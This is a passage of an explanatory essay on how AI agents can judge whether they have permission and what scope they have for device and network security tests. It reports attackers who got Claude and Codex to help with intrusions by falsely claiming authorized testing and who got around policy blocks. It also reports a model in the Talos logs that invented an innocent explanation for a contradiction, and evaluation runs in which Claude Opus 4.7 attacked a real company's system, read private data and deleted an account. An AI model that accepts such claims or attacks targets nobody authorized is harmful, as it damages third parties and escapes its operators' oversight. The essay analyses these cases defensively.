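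The proposed defence would do little for device testers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports details from people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a particular accreditation that about 300 people have, and carry out the tests personally. The plans don't address AI agents. A professional who lets an agent do the scanning might therefore lose the defence, although the Home Office was still refining the proposals.

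Supporters of a broader defence argue that the present law holds back defenders while criminals ignore it. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 makes this case in Computer Weekly for tests by AI agents. The science minister rejected an earlier attempt in January 2025 because criminals might use it as a loophole. This concern is reasonable, since an attacker can also claim to be doing research, but it supports careful conditions better than it supports a defence so narrow that few researchers could use it.

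### Four hard cases

A customer who rents a router from an internet provider has it at home and knows the administrator password, but the provider owns it and may manage it remotely. The customer can let an agent read the settings that the provider leaves open to customers, and can permit tests of their own laptop and printer. The agent needs the provider's permission to open the router or replace its firmware. An agent told to "check my home network" could easily miss this distinction, because every device in the house is connected to the router.

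The buyer of a second-hand camera can permit an agent to open it and study its firmware, but the camera may still be linked to the previous owner's cloud account. If the agent finds a stored login for that account, using it would mean entering someone else's account, even though the login came from the buyer's own property. The simplest solution is to test the camera offline or ask the previous owner to unlink it. The old account may also be a sign that the seller stole the camera, in which case the buyer may not own it.

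**A tenant's smart lock.** If the landlord owns the lock, the landlord, not the tenant, must authorize any changes to it, such as replacing its firmware. But an installed lock protects the tenant's home and may record when the tenant comes and goes, so the tenant must also agree to any access to those records and any period when the door may not lock. If the tenant bought the lock, the tenant can permit work on it but may still need the landlord's agreement to change the door.

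In 2016 The Christian Science Monitor reported on a woman who was considering an implanted nerve stimulator for chronic pain and wanted her husband, a security researcher, to hack it first. She worried that someone could tamper with its remote charger. At the time, he could do little without risking a lawsuit from the manufacturer. The copyright exemption has since removed part of that risk.

Any test on a device in her body would need her consent, but her consent would not make the test safe. She and her husband would probably know less than the manufacturer about how the device fails, and an agent's mistake could injure her. Testing a spare unit on a bench would give much of the same information without that danger. A careful tester may therefore have good reason to refuse even an authorized test.

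In the first three cases, the tester can manage the difficulty by dividing the work into separate acts and asking who can permit each one. Asking only who owns the device would give the wrong answer for at least some of those acts.

### "I own it, so I may test it"

People who test their own devices often rely on this argument, and it is partly right. Someone who buys a camera shouldn't need the maker's permission to open it. If makers could veto such research, they could also keep their products' faults hidden. The copyright exemption supports this view, since it requires only a lawfully acquired device and good-faith research. But the argument depends on three separate premises:

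1. The person owns the hardware.
2. The person owns every system that the test reaches.
3. Nobody else could be harmed.

The engineer with the five peripherals satisfied the first premise. The second held less clearly, because the agent also used the microphone maker's server. That premise failed much more seriously in a case described by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A man used Claude Code to study how his own robot vacuum communicated with its maker's cloud, and gained access to roughly 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people.

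The third premise can be false even when the whole test happens at the owner's desk. The tool that kept the webcam's recording light off didn't harm the engineer, but someone else could use a similar one to record people without their knowledge. Because of this risk, what the tester does with the result should be considered separately from whether to allow the test. The risk doesn't justify forbidding the test, since the maker can't fix a fault that nobody has found.

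When all three premises are true, the argument is strong. For example, an agent needs little more than its user's instruction to read the firmware of the user's spare camera with the network disconnected. Some premises are easier for an agent to check than others. It usually has to take the user's word for who owns the hardware, but it can often tell from a network address that its next command will reach something outside the test setup.

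In the lock example, the company may well own both the office door lock and the three samples. If so, its ownership would let it permit attacks on all four. The agent should still leave the office lock alone because the company did not name it as a target and the people inside the office rely on it.

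## How an agent can tell whether it has permission

An agent can judge whether someone is entitled to permit a test only from evidence, such as a sentence in its instructions or a letter in a folder. A dishonest user can fake some of this evidence in seconds.

### Evidence from easiest to hardest to fake

| Evidence | What a dishonest user needs to fake it | What remains open if it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
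| A sentence in the prompt | A keyboard | Whether the user is right |
| An uploaded letter | A few minutes with a word processor | Whether the signatory had the right to sign |
| The operator's configuration | Control of the harness | Whether the operator checked anything |
| A user whose identity the provider has checked | A false identity or a stolen account | Which devices the user may test |
| A signed statement naming the device's serial number | The grantor's secret signing key | Whether the grantor had the right to permit the test |
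| Confirmation from the grantor by a separate channel | Control of the grantor's phone, email or staff | Whether the grantor had the right to permit the test |

The operator sets up the harness and puts instructions and limits in its configuration. The configuration is stronger evidence of permission than a letter only if the operator and the user are different people. For example, a manager at a testing firm might load a list of the client's devices that an employee can't edit. But someone who runs an agent on their own laptop can write anything in the configuration. One extortionist described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) kept a scope file for each target, as a legitimate tester might.

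A signed statement relies on a pair of digital keys. The grantor signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether someone has changed it since. To rely on one, the harness would have to:

1. get the public key from a source that the user doesn't control
2. check the signature and the dates
3. read the serial number from the connected device and compare it with the statement
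4. check that the statement allows the next command

If the user supplies the public key, the statement is no better evidence of permission than a letter, because the user could have created both the public and private keys. Some debug interfaces already require a similar certificate before they open, but none of the published device cases mentions an agent that received one.

To confirm permission through a separate channel, the harness, or a person running it, contacts the grantor using contact details that the user didn't provide. The grantor's answer must also bypass the user. This is slow, but it lets the grantor answer a question about a specific act, such as replacing the firmware on one lock.

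Evidence that is hard to fake may still provide little information about which devices the tester may test. A thorough identity check establishes who the tester is, but an ordinary letter from the lock company could name the three sample locks. The tester needs both kinds of evidence. Even a phone call to the grantor can't settle everything, since the client in the Iowa courthouse case would have confirmed that it had ordered a test.

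### False claims that worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Instances of Claude worked on parts of the operation without seeing its wider purpose, so no single instance may have been able to see that the campaign as a whole contradicted the operators' claims.

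The operators still made the main decisions, approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic calls these points "authorization gates", but the operators had no right to authorize the attacks. Many harnesses also pause to ask the user for approval. This can catch an agent's mistakes, but it only confirms that the user wants the action, and a dishonest user will approve an unauthorized one.

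Anthropic detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, which was much harder to explain as routine testing than any single request. It banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

A far less skilled attacker made similar claims in 2026, usually that he was doing authorized testing or security research. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 of his agent sessions, which he left on someone else's server and researchers at OALABS later analysed. The logs contain only nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, and he got around most of them.

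The attacker was blocked ten times in 1,000 sessions, but this isn't a refusal rate because he also used the agents for other things, such as editing his résumé. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which the agents often recognized as an unlikely part of the legitimate test he claimed to be running. By then, they had already helped him steal the data.

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos examined logs from other attackers and found that an unverified claim to own the equipment was often enough to get a model's help. One user claimed to be testing a home network's defences against floods of traffic. A model had already given the user the basic tool when it emerged that the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly from then on.

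In another case from Talos, a model objected to a bulk email project because the recipients had never joined the sender's service. When the user claimed that they had, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Noticing a contradiction does little good if the agent then accepts an unsupported claim as resolving it.

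In these cases, several models accepted claims they had no way to check, and they tended to express doubts too late. The cases come from attackers who left logs behind or were caught by a provider, so they can't show how often models reject a false claim immediately.

### Checking the user instead

Providers can also check the person who makes the claim. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and verified professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks. OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. The technology news site The Stack reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had introduced two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red.

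| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Confirming and fixing weaknesses, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized security tests, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Confirming weaknesses, malware analysis, incident response |
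| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process for individuals includes a government ID check and customer screening. Since October 1, 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device used to log in. When a user registers the key, it must give OpenAI signed information about which model of key it is. OpenAI's published requirements include no similar evidence about the device the user wants to test.

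Organizations go through a business check. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the customer's administrators then choose which employees and projects get access, and the customer is responsible for testing only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to assess.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organizations for their legal name, address and registration number. Its reviewers prefer evidence they can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually don't accept a screenshot. An agent could sensibly apply the same preference to a letter giving permission to test a device.

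Anthropic requires in-house and government teams that want Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Teams give this general assurance when they apply, and under the published requirements they don't have to show the permission for each later test. Outside testing firms need different evidence, such as an accreditation or, for smaller firms, proof of recent work.

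Neither programme gives a user rights over a particular device, as OpenAI makes clear for Daybreak. A fully verified lock tester who connects the agent to the office lock instead of a sample is still fully verified, so that status doesn't show whether the tester has permission to test the office lock.

An AI provider's approval may also not cover a hired tester's work for a client. By default, Anthropic grants access only for work on an organization's own systems and for independent research such as bug bounties, and it requires separate approval for client work. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal security work and excludes security services offered to others.

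Identity checks can also fail. The attacker in the OALABS logs used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, so a check on the account holder would have identified the wrong person. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and it reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. One extortionist claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties from two companies he had broken into, and a record of such payments would look like good evidence that someone is an honest researcher.

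The providers' security requirements make some of this harder. A stolen password alone won't open an account that needs a physical security key, and a stolen access key is less useful if it expires within a week. But OpenAI had to withdraw access from some individual users after a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

### How much a claim should change the agent's mind

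A simple calculation with invented figures shows why some evidence of permission is much stronger than other evidence. Suppose an agent receives 20,000 requests to test devices, of which 95% are legitimate. Honest users claim permission 99% of the time and dishonest users 90% of the time. Among honest users, 60% have a signed statement that names the device, compared with only 0.5% of dishonest users.

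| Requests | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Share that is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| With a claim of permission | 18,810 | 900 | 95.4% |
| Without a claim | 190 | 100 | 65.5% |
| With a signed statement | 11,400 | 5 | 99.96% |
| Without a signed statement | 7,600 | 995 | 88.4% |

The claim barely changes the probability because both groups make it almost equally often. The general rule is easiest to see with odds, the number of legitimate requests for each one that is not:

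odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of honest users who have it ÷ share of dishonest users who have it)

The odds start at 19 to 1. The claim alone multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, which gives about 21 to 1. The signed statement alone multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.005 = 120, which gives 2,280 to 1.

Whether 21 to 1 is good enough depends on what the user wants to do. If the agent weighs benefits against harms, it should help based on a claim only if the harm from helping one dishonest user would be less than about 21 times the benefit of helping one honest user. Reading the firmware of a spare camera probably passes that test, but unlocking a door that the agent can't see probably doesn't.

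The probability that a request is legitimate also depends on how common legitimate requests of that kind are. Suppose only half the requests of some riskier kind are legitimate, for example because they involve devices on a distant network. A user's claim to have permission then raises the probability from 50% to 52.4%, while a signed statement raises it to 99.2%. Repeating the claim shouldn't raise it much further, because someone who has lied once can easily lie again. A letter typed by the same user adds little for the same reason.

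Missing evidence is harder to interpret. In the example, 88.4% of the requests without a signed statement are legitimate, so an agent that refused them all would turn away 7,600 honest users while stopping 995 dishonest ones. A missing claim of permission changes the probability more, but it is also the easiest gap to fill, because the agent can ask for one and anyone can answer yes.

The example also treats every honest user as having permission, but some honest users are wrong about who owns a device or which device is connected. Testing the device can harm its owner even when the user's mistake is sincere.

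### Whether the duty lies wholly elsewhere

Help Net Security suggests that it may be impossible to draw a reliable line between honest testers and criminals who describe their work in the same way. Someone could go further and argue that agents should not be expected to check permission at all:

1. An agent knows only what its instructions and tools tell it.
2. A dishonest user can control or forge all of that.
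3. The agent therefore can't establish whether it has permission.
4. Nobody can have a duty to do something impossible.
5. The duty to check permission therefore lies wholly with others, such as the user, the client and the provider.

The first premise is true, and the second is often true. A person who owns the laptop, runs the harness and writes the prompt can show the agent almost anything. But they can't forge a signature as easily as a sentence, because a signature requires the grantor's secret key. If the provider or an independent operator runs the check, the user can't simply invent the result. The second premise therefore holds only in some set-ups, and a provider or client can change the set-up.

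The third premise is true only if "establish" means "prove beyond doubt". People who give or check permission rarely have that kind of proof. A security guard who calls the contact named in a tester's letter could still be talking to an accomplice, but the call makes deception harder. An agent can likewise become more or less confident that it has permission, and use that confidence to decide whether to continue.

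Even if an agent could never verify permission, it could still notice contradictions, ask about them and stop. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal research models broke into a company's system during what was meant to be an exercise, and stopped after concluding by itself that the system was not part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 has also responded to signs of missing permission, which is relevant to agents with the wrong target. The blocks in the OALABS logs are weaker evidence of the same ability.

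A dishonest user can answer any question with another lie, as the sender of the bulk email did, which seriously limits what asking can achieve against attackers. However, an honest user who has made a mistake has every reason to answer truthfully. If the agent finds a stranger's name in a second-hand camera, or a serial number that isn't on the lock company's list, the user may be glad to learn about it before the next command. If most users are honest, as in the example, many of the problems an agent notices will be mistakes of this kind.

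Asking also works better when the agent knows what answer would settle the question. If a lock's serial number isn't on the list, a corrected list from the company is new evidence, while "I have permission" only repeats the original claim. The agent should stop work on that lock until it gets evidence like the corrected list, but it can continue with the other locks.

The agent shouldn't be the only safeguard. The client knows which devices it owns, the provider can see patterns across sessions, and users are responsible for what they ask an agent to do. But if only these parties had a duty to check permission, each could assume that another had done it, and the agent might be the only one to see the actual serial number before the damage is done.

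### What strict demands cost

An agent that required a signed statement before every test would shut out many people who have a right to do the work. A hobbyist who owns a camera or someone repairing a neighbour's television usually has no signing key. The maker may have gone out of business or may not want anyone to examine the device. The engineer who tested five peripherals could have offered only a claim of ownership, so under such a rule the weakness in the webcam's recording light might not have been found.

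Current safeguards interrupt this kind of user. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), who writes a private blog about security and hardware, describes how a safeguard stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer went through the verification process the same day. The safeguards examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user hasn't seen can trigger them.

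Verification doesn't remove the problem for people who work alone, because individuals can apply only for the defensive tiers. An independent hardware tester therefore can't get the access that both companies reserve for penetration tests. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is a long time for someone responding to an attack on a factory controller. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but those decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

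The OALABS researchers argue that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. Talos saw one attacker switch to a second model, which completed the task without question. This is a good reason not to demand strong evidence of permission for every act, but a weaker reason to stop demanding it for dangerous ones, because refusal can still prevent an honest mistake and the less restrictive model may be less capable.

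The agent can instead ask for evidence in proportion to what could go wrong. In the lock example, the user's word should be enough for the agent to read the startup messages of a labelled sample. It could reasonably ask for the company's list of serial numbers before it replaces any firmware. A phone call to the company is worth the delay before the agent sends an unlock command over the network that the samples share with the office door.

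## What the scope of a device test covers

A phone call to the lock company can confirm that the tester has permission, but "yes, you may test the samples" doesn't tell the agent whether it may erase one. The agent also needs to know the scope, and it should treat the permitted targets, acts, times and conditions as a set of combinations, not as separate lists. A condition is something that must be true when the agent sends the command, for example that it has already saved a copy of the original firmware. If S is the set, a command is in scope only when

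(target, act, time, condition) ∈ S

A list of targets supplies only one of the four parts. A separate list of acts still isn't enough, because a grantor may permit an act on one target and not on another. Suppose the lock company wants to use one sample for destructive work, one for ordinary changes and one for comparison:

| Act | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the startup messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
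| Copy the firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the firmware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write to one-time-programmable memory | Yes | No | No |

The company permits nine of the 12 combinations of three locks and four acts. An agent given the locks and acts in separate lists would conclude that it could do all 12, and nobody could undo two of the three that the company doesn't permit.

Time limits and conditions narrow the scope further. The company might permit new firmware on sample B only in March and require a person's approval for each permanent write to sample A. The drone maker DJI sets a time limit in its invitation-only *External Product Security Officer Program*. Researchers receive money to buy a particular product and normally have two months to report. DJI can reclaim the money from anyone who tests beyond the authorized scope.

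### What rules of engagement contain

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard uses "scope" for what testers will test and "rules of engagement" for how they will test it. An agent needs both before it can judge a command, so a wider definition of scope that covers both is more useful here.

Scarfone and colleagues provide a template for rules of engagement, with a list of systems the testers may test and an "exclude list" of systems they may not. Their example of an exclusion is a payroll database too important to risk. An exclude list protects against mistakes in the target list, such as an address range that is too broad. A device on neither list is out of scope, but an agent could wrongly infer that it may test any device that nobody excluded.

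The rules should describe permitted methods in detail. If testers may crack passwords, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state how they may obtain them. They also recommend listing prohibited acts, such as creating or changing files, unambiguously. The engineer's ban on "mutating" five peripherals was ambiguous because it didn't make clear whether a restart counted.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard includes a question for the client about what the testers should do after they break into a system. They might look for further weaknesses, try to gain full control or leave the stored passwords alone. An agent that gets a console on a lock may face this choice within seconds, so the client should answer before the test starts.

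Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing an operational site in the evening, when fewer people are working, but that could be a bad choice for a door lock. If a test accidentally opens the office door at 3 p.m., someone will probably notice, but at 9 p.m. the building may stay open all night.

The template calls for rules on how testers gather, store, send and destroy data. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard says testers should not view or download certain data, even when the goal is to reach it. They can instead prove access by showing a database's structure or the permissions on a file. An agent makes this harder because everything its tools return goes to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The client should decide in advance whether firmware or customer records may go there.

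The rules also need criteria for stopping and emergency contacts, with two ways to reach each person at any hour. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers stop work on the affected systems after an incident and wait for approval to resume. This could be awkward for an agent that works overnight, as one did on the video capture dongle, because it has to wait if it meets a stop condition while everyone is asleep.

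Neither guide has a separate entry for irreversible acts. The template covers what testers should do afterwards with files they have created or changed, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard has the client accept that systems may crash. These provisions suit a server that its owner can restart or restore. A device test also needs separate permission for irreversible acts, which AppSec Labs requires from its clients. That permission should name the unit, the exact act and the person who approves it.

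### What hardware adds

The scope of a device test can start from a list of the device's parts. *IoT Penetration Testing*, the security firm Payatu's summary of the OWASP guide, recommends matching the product to the guide's list of components and treating each one present as a potential item in the scope. For example, OWASP lists the installed firmware separately from the update mechanism, and a client may want a tester to read the firmware without attacking the update mechanism.

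The OWASP method also includes deciding how much physical access the imagined attacker has and what rights they have on the device. A company that wants to know what a stranger on the street could do to its lock may have no reason to let the tester open its case.

The scope should identify individual units by serial number, because a model name would also cover every unit that customers own. An agent may conclude from one sample that the whole model has a weakness, but it may send commands only to the listed units.

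A companion app is hard to separate from the server behind it. The agent can alter its copy of the app on a test phone without affecting anyone else, but the altered app sends every request to the maker's cloud. In its bounty rules, DJI classifies faults in the servers behind its apps as web faults, not app faults. Anyone who writes a scope that permits tests of "the app" should therefore specify whether it includes the server.

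Cloud servers often hold several organizations' data on the same physical storage, according to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. Testers need the provider's permission and a security contact there to call if they find a weakness that affects other customers.

The scope should treat listening to radio signals separately from transmitting. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish passive scanning, which sends nothing, from active scanning, which tries to connect to the devices it finds. They advise active Bluetooth scans only when testers are certain that the devices belong to the organization, because many people nearby carry personal ones. Even passive scanning can collect a neighbour's data, so the rules should cover how that data is handled.

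### The DJI Romo vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who led AI strategy at a holiday rental company, studied his own robot vacuum and gained access to roughly 7,000 others. In February 2026, he wanted to drive his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller, and Android Authority reports that he used Claude Code to analyse DJI's app.

The fullest account is The Verge's, which the blog Digitpatrox reposted as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Azdoufal extracted an access token from his own vacuum. The token should have given him access only to his own data, but when his remote-control program used it to connect to DJI's servers, other vacuums responded too. He said he could steer them, watch and listen through them, and see floor plans of their owners' homes. He also said he had tried out the controls and camera with a friend.

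Azdoufal and The Verge both told DJI about the problem. On February 10, Azdoufal gave a Verge journalist a live demonstration. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages, which included serial numbers and the rooms the vacuums were cleaning. The journalist also got the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had reviewed. Azdoufal used it to find the vacuum, see that it was cleaning the living room and produce an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

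By then, DJI had blocked him from steering the colleague's vacuum or using its camera and microphone. By the next morning, his program couldn't reach any vacuum, including his own.

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the previous week. It later admitted that its first fix, on February 8, had not reached all its servers, and that it had completed a second on February 10. DJI said it had found the fault itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* adds that two independent researchers then reported the same fault, and that the company found no evidence of misuse of user data.

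DJI also told The Verge that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices. This is hard to reconcile with the demonstration, unless DJI was counting only access to live video. Azdoufal reported the fault, but he also collected a large amount of other people's data. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still describes him as having reported the fault rather than exploited it.

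According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI confirmed paying an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

### When the vacuum test went too far

Discovering unexpected access means learning that it exists, confirming it means doing the minimum needed to show that it is real, and using it means doing anything beyond that.

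| What happened | Whose devices | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The program connected with Azdoufal's token | His own | Intended work |
| Thousands of vacuums responded | Mostly strangers' | Discovering |
| He looked up the colleague's vacuum | The colleague's, with a serial number the colleague supplied | Confirming |
| He collected over 100,000 messages | Mostly strangers' | Using |

As an owner, Azdoufal could permit tests of his own vacuum. A scope violation is a command outside the scope, so receiving a stranger's data isn't one by itself. If his program first requested only his own vacuum's messages, the fault at that moment was entirely DJI's, but if it requested every message on the server, the request was already too broad. The published accounts don't show which it requested.

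He had clearly exceeded the scope by the time of the demonstration, because he knew by then that the data came from other people's homes and collected it anyway. DJI's servers accepted his token, but that didn't authorize him to collect the data, just as having a working password doesn't give someone permission to use an account.

DJI had just announced that the problem was resolved, and the best defence of Azdoufal's demonstration is that it showed this was false. He also argued that following the rules would have left the fault open for longer. But the colleague's vacuum alone would have been enough to prove DJI wrong. The other 6,700 devices mainly showed the scale of the problem, which DJI could have worked out from its own records.

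DJI's July 2025 bounty terms probably applied. They authorized tests that did not endanger users' privacy, and prohibited researchers from downloading DJI's data or disclosing a fault without permission. The collection and the demonstration seem to have broken these rules. Azdoufal may never have agreed to the terms, but then he also lacked the authorization they offered. The later payment doesn't establish what DJI permitted at the time.

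A bounty can also tempt researchers to exceed their authorization. By November 2026, DJI's rules based the reward partly on how many users a fault affects, but prohibited any access to those users' data. An agent told to earn the largest possible bounty would have reason to count devices it must not access. Testers can avoid this by using two accounts of their own and letting the company do the count.

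The Verge's account doesn't mention any warning from Claude Code. The agent may only have written the program and never seen the responses. It could still have kept to the likely scope by making the program request and accept messages only from the vacuum with Azdoufal's serial number. An agent that sees thousands of unknown serial numbers should stop collecting data, tell the user and suggest reporting the fault. DJI's bounty terms from February 2025 required researchers who had accidentally taken its data to inform the company and promptly destroy every copy.

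### When the rules are silent

Stated scope is what the grantor has expressed, and inferred scope is what the agent concludes from the purpose of the work, the setting and ordinary practice. Azdoufal wanted to drive his own vacuum, so an agent could infer that the scope was that one vacuum, even if nobody had written that down.

DJI's terms of February 2025 prohibited access to other people's accounts without their consent. The terms of July 2025 left researchers to infer a lot. For example, they prohibited "harmful or uncontrollable" testing without defining either word. The rules of November 2026 are much clearer, requiring researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop exploiting a weakness once they have verified it. Since the wording changed at least twice in two years, an agent should save the version it relies on.

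No written scope can list every small step. If the lock company lets an agent read a sample's startup messages but doesn't mention restarting it, the agent can reasonably infer that it may restart the lock, because the messages appear only at startup. An agent should infer permission for an unlisted act only if all of these hold:

1. The act affects a listed target.
2. A permitted act requires it.
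3. Someone can undo it with the means available.
4. It puts nobody else's device, data or safety at risk.

If any of these is false or doubtful, the agent should ask. It should never infer permission to test an unlisted target, since whoever authorized the test may have no right to permit work on that target.

An agent has more freedom to infer unstated limits on its scope than to infer unstated permissions. Suppose the company permits unlock commands to sample A, and an employee then installs that lock on a storeroom door. The written permission still covers the command, but the company probably assumed the lock would be on a bench. The agent should check before sending it.

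If an agent asked too many questions, people would find it tiresome and might start giving approval without reading them. The agent can reduce this problem by asking most of its questions before the test.

Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to take questions about scope to the client's named contact. They also advise testers to depart from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or whoever is in charge. In the lock example, the tester can explain what the company meant, but only the company can add a target. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard calls for a signed document for extra work because it can be hard to establish who agreed to what after an informal request.

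### A scope for the lock example

The lock company's scope could fit on one page. The company signs as the owner of the locks and attaches its hosting provider's written consent for the cloud tests. The permission runs through March, on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., while a named employee is in the office and can secure the door by hand. The page lists the serial number of each lock, including the one on the office door.

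| Target | Allowed | Ask the company first | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | Read startup messages; copy firmware; replace firmware after saving a copy | Each write to one-time-programmable memory | Any test while the lock is on a door in use |
| Sample B | Read startup messages; copy firmware; replace firmware after saving a copy | Changes to the bootloader | Writes to one-time-programmable memory |
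| Sample C | Read startup messages; copy firmware | Changes to settings | Replacing firmware; writes to one-time-programmable memory |
| Radio | Listen and connect to the three samples | Tests that could disturb nearby devices | Connecting to any other device |
| Companion app | Use and alter it on the test phone | Installing an altered copy on a second phone | Employees' own phones |
| Cloud service | Ordinary use of the test account | Attacks between two test accounts, once the company opens a second | Customers' accounts; attempts to overload the service |
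| Office-door lock | Nothing | Nothing | Every command, including requests for information |
| Credential found in firmware | Record where it is and what it seems to open; store it encrypted | Trying it on a sample over a cable | Trying it on the cloud service, the office-door lock or any other device |
| Anything not listed | Small steps that meet the four conditions above | Other acts on the samples, the test phone or the test account | Every other target |

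The agent must stop the affected work and call the company's contact if:

- a reply contains a serial number that is not one of the samples'
- a sample stops responding
- another customer's data appears
- the office-door lock reacts in any way

The company decides when work can resume.

The ban on the office-door lock has no exception for harmless requests because they would add nothing to the test. A complete ban is also easier for the agent to follow and for software to check.

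Suppose the agent finds an administrator key in sample A's firmware. The key may give access, and the agent can record it without asking anyone. With the company's approval, it tries the key on sample B over the serial cable. If the key works, the agent has confirmed that at least two locks share it. The company can check its production records to see how many other locks have the same key, so the agent has no reason to try it on the office door.

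## When the agent has the wrong target

The scope for the lock test lists every lock by serial number, but this protects the office door only if the agent knows which lock its next command will reach. Target identity means which particular device or system a command reaches. An agent that gets this wrong can attack one target while holding valid permission only for another.

Three errors can lead an agent to attack the wrong target. It may confuse two devices, as Codex did with the Samsung television and the computer that controlled it. It may mistake a real system for a simulated one and treat an attack on it as harmless. Or it may correctly identify a system as real but treat anything it can reach as an authorized target.

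These errors need different corrections. An agent that may have confused two locks can check the serial number to see which one it is connected to. An agent that thought it was in a simulation should stop when it sees evidence that the system is live. That evidence doesn't help an agent that already knew the system was live but assumed it had permission, which has to find out who permitted the attack.

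### Four exercises that reached real organizations

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

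The outside company Irregular built all the exercises as capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model receives an invented scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in each prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such tests.

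No prompt specified which systems the model could test or limited where it could look for the flag, so the models had to work out what was in scope themselves, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The attacks were still unauthorized, because the organizations had never agreed to them and Anthropic had no right to agree on their behalf.

### Resampling

Anthropic relied partly on resampling to find out why the models attacked. In resampling, researchers cut off the record of an incident just before a decision and have the model continue many times. They can also edit the record first, for example by replacing a real company's name with an invented one, to see whether the model decides differently. This gives an estimate of how often the model would make the same decision and what the decision depended on, which the original run alone can't provide.

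The researchers also inserted questions into the records, such as whether the target was real. In another test, they showed single pieces of evidence to copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the run.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these methods. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from the systems under attack, and models graded most of the results. Each rerun also started from a record that could already contain hours of bad behavior, which may have encouraged more of it. Comparisons between an edited and an unedited record are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

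### A real company with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in an invented company's chat application. It attacked the intended application for about 1,800 actions without finding it. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the invented one. The model attacked this real company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records, read private data and deleted an account.

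In all four runs, the model recognized that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. When researchers inserted a question about this, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers, since the exercise network could reach the site.

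The model was less sure of this than its actions suggest. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That is a good reason to stop and ask before attacking. Ownership or permission came up in the model's written reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns, so it may never have considered these odds during the attack. When researchers asked exactly who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

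Anthropic then edited the record to see what would hold the model back:

| Change to the record | Samples in which the model acted on the real company's system | Samples with changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
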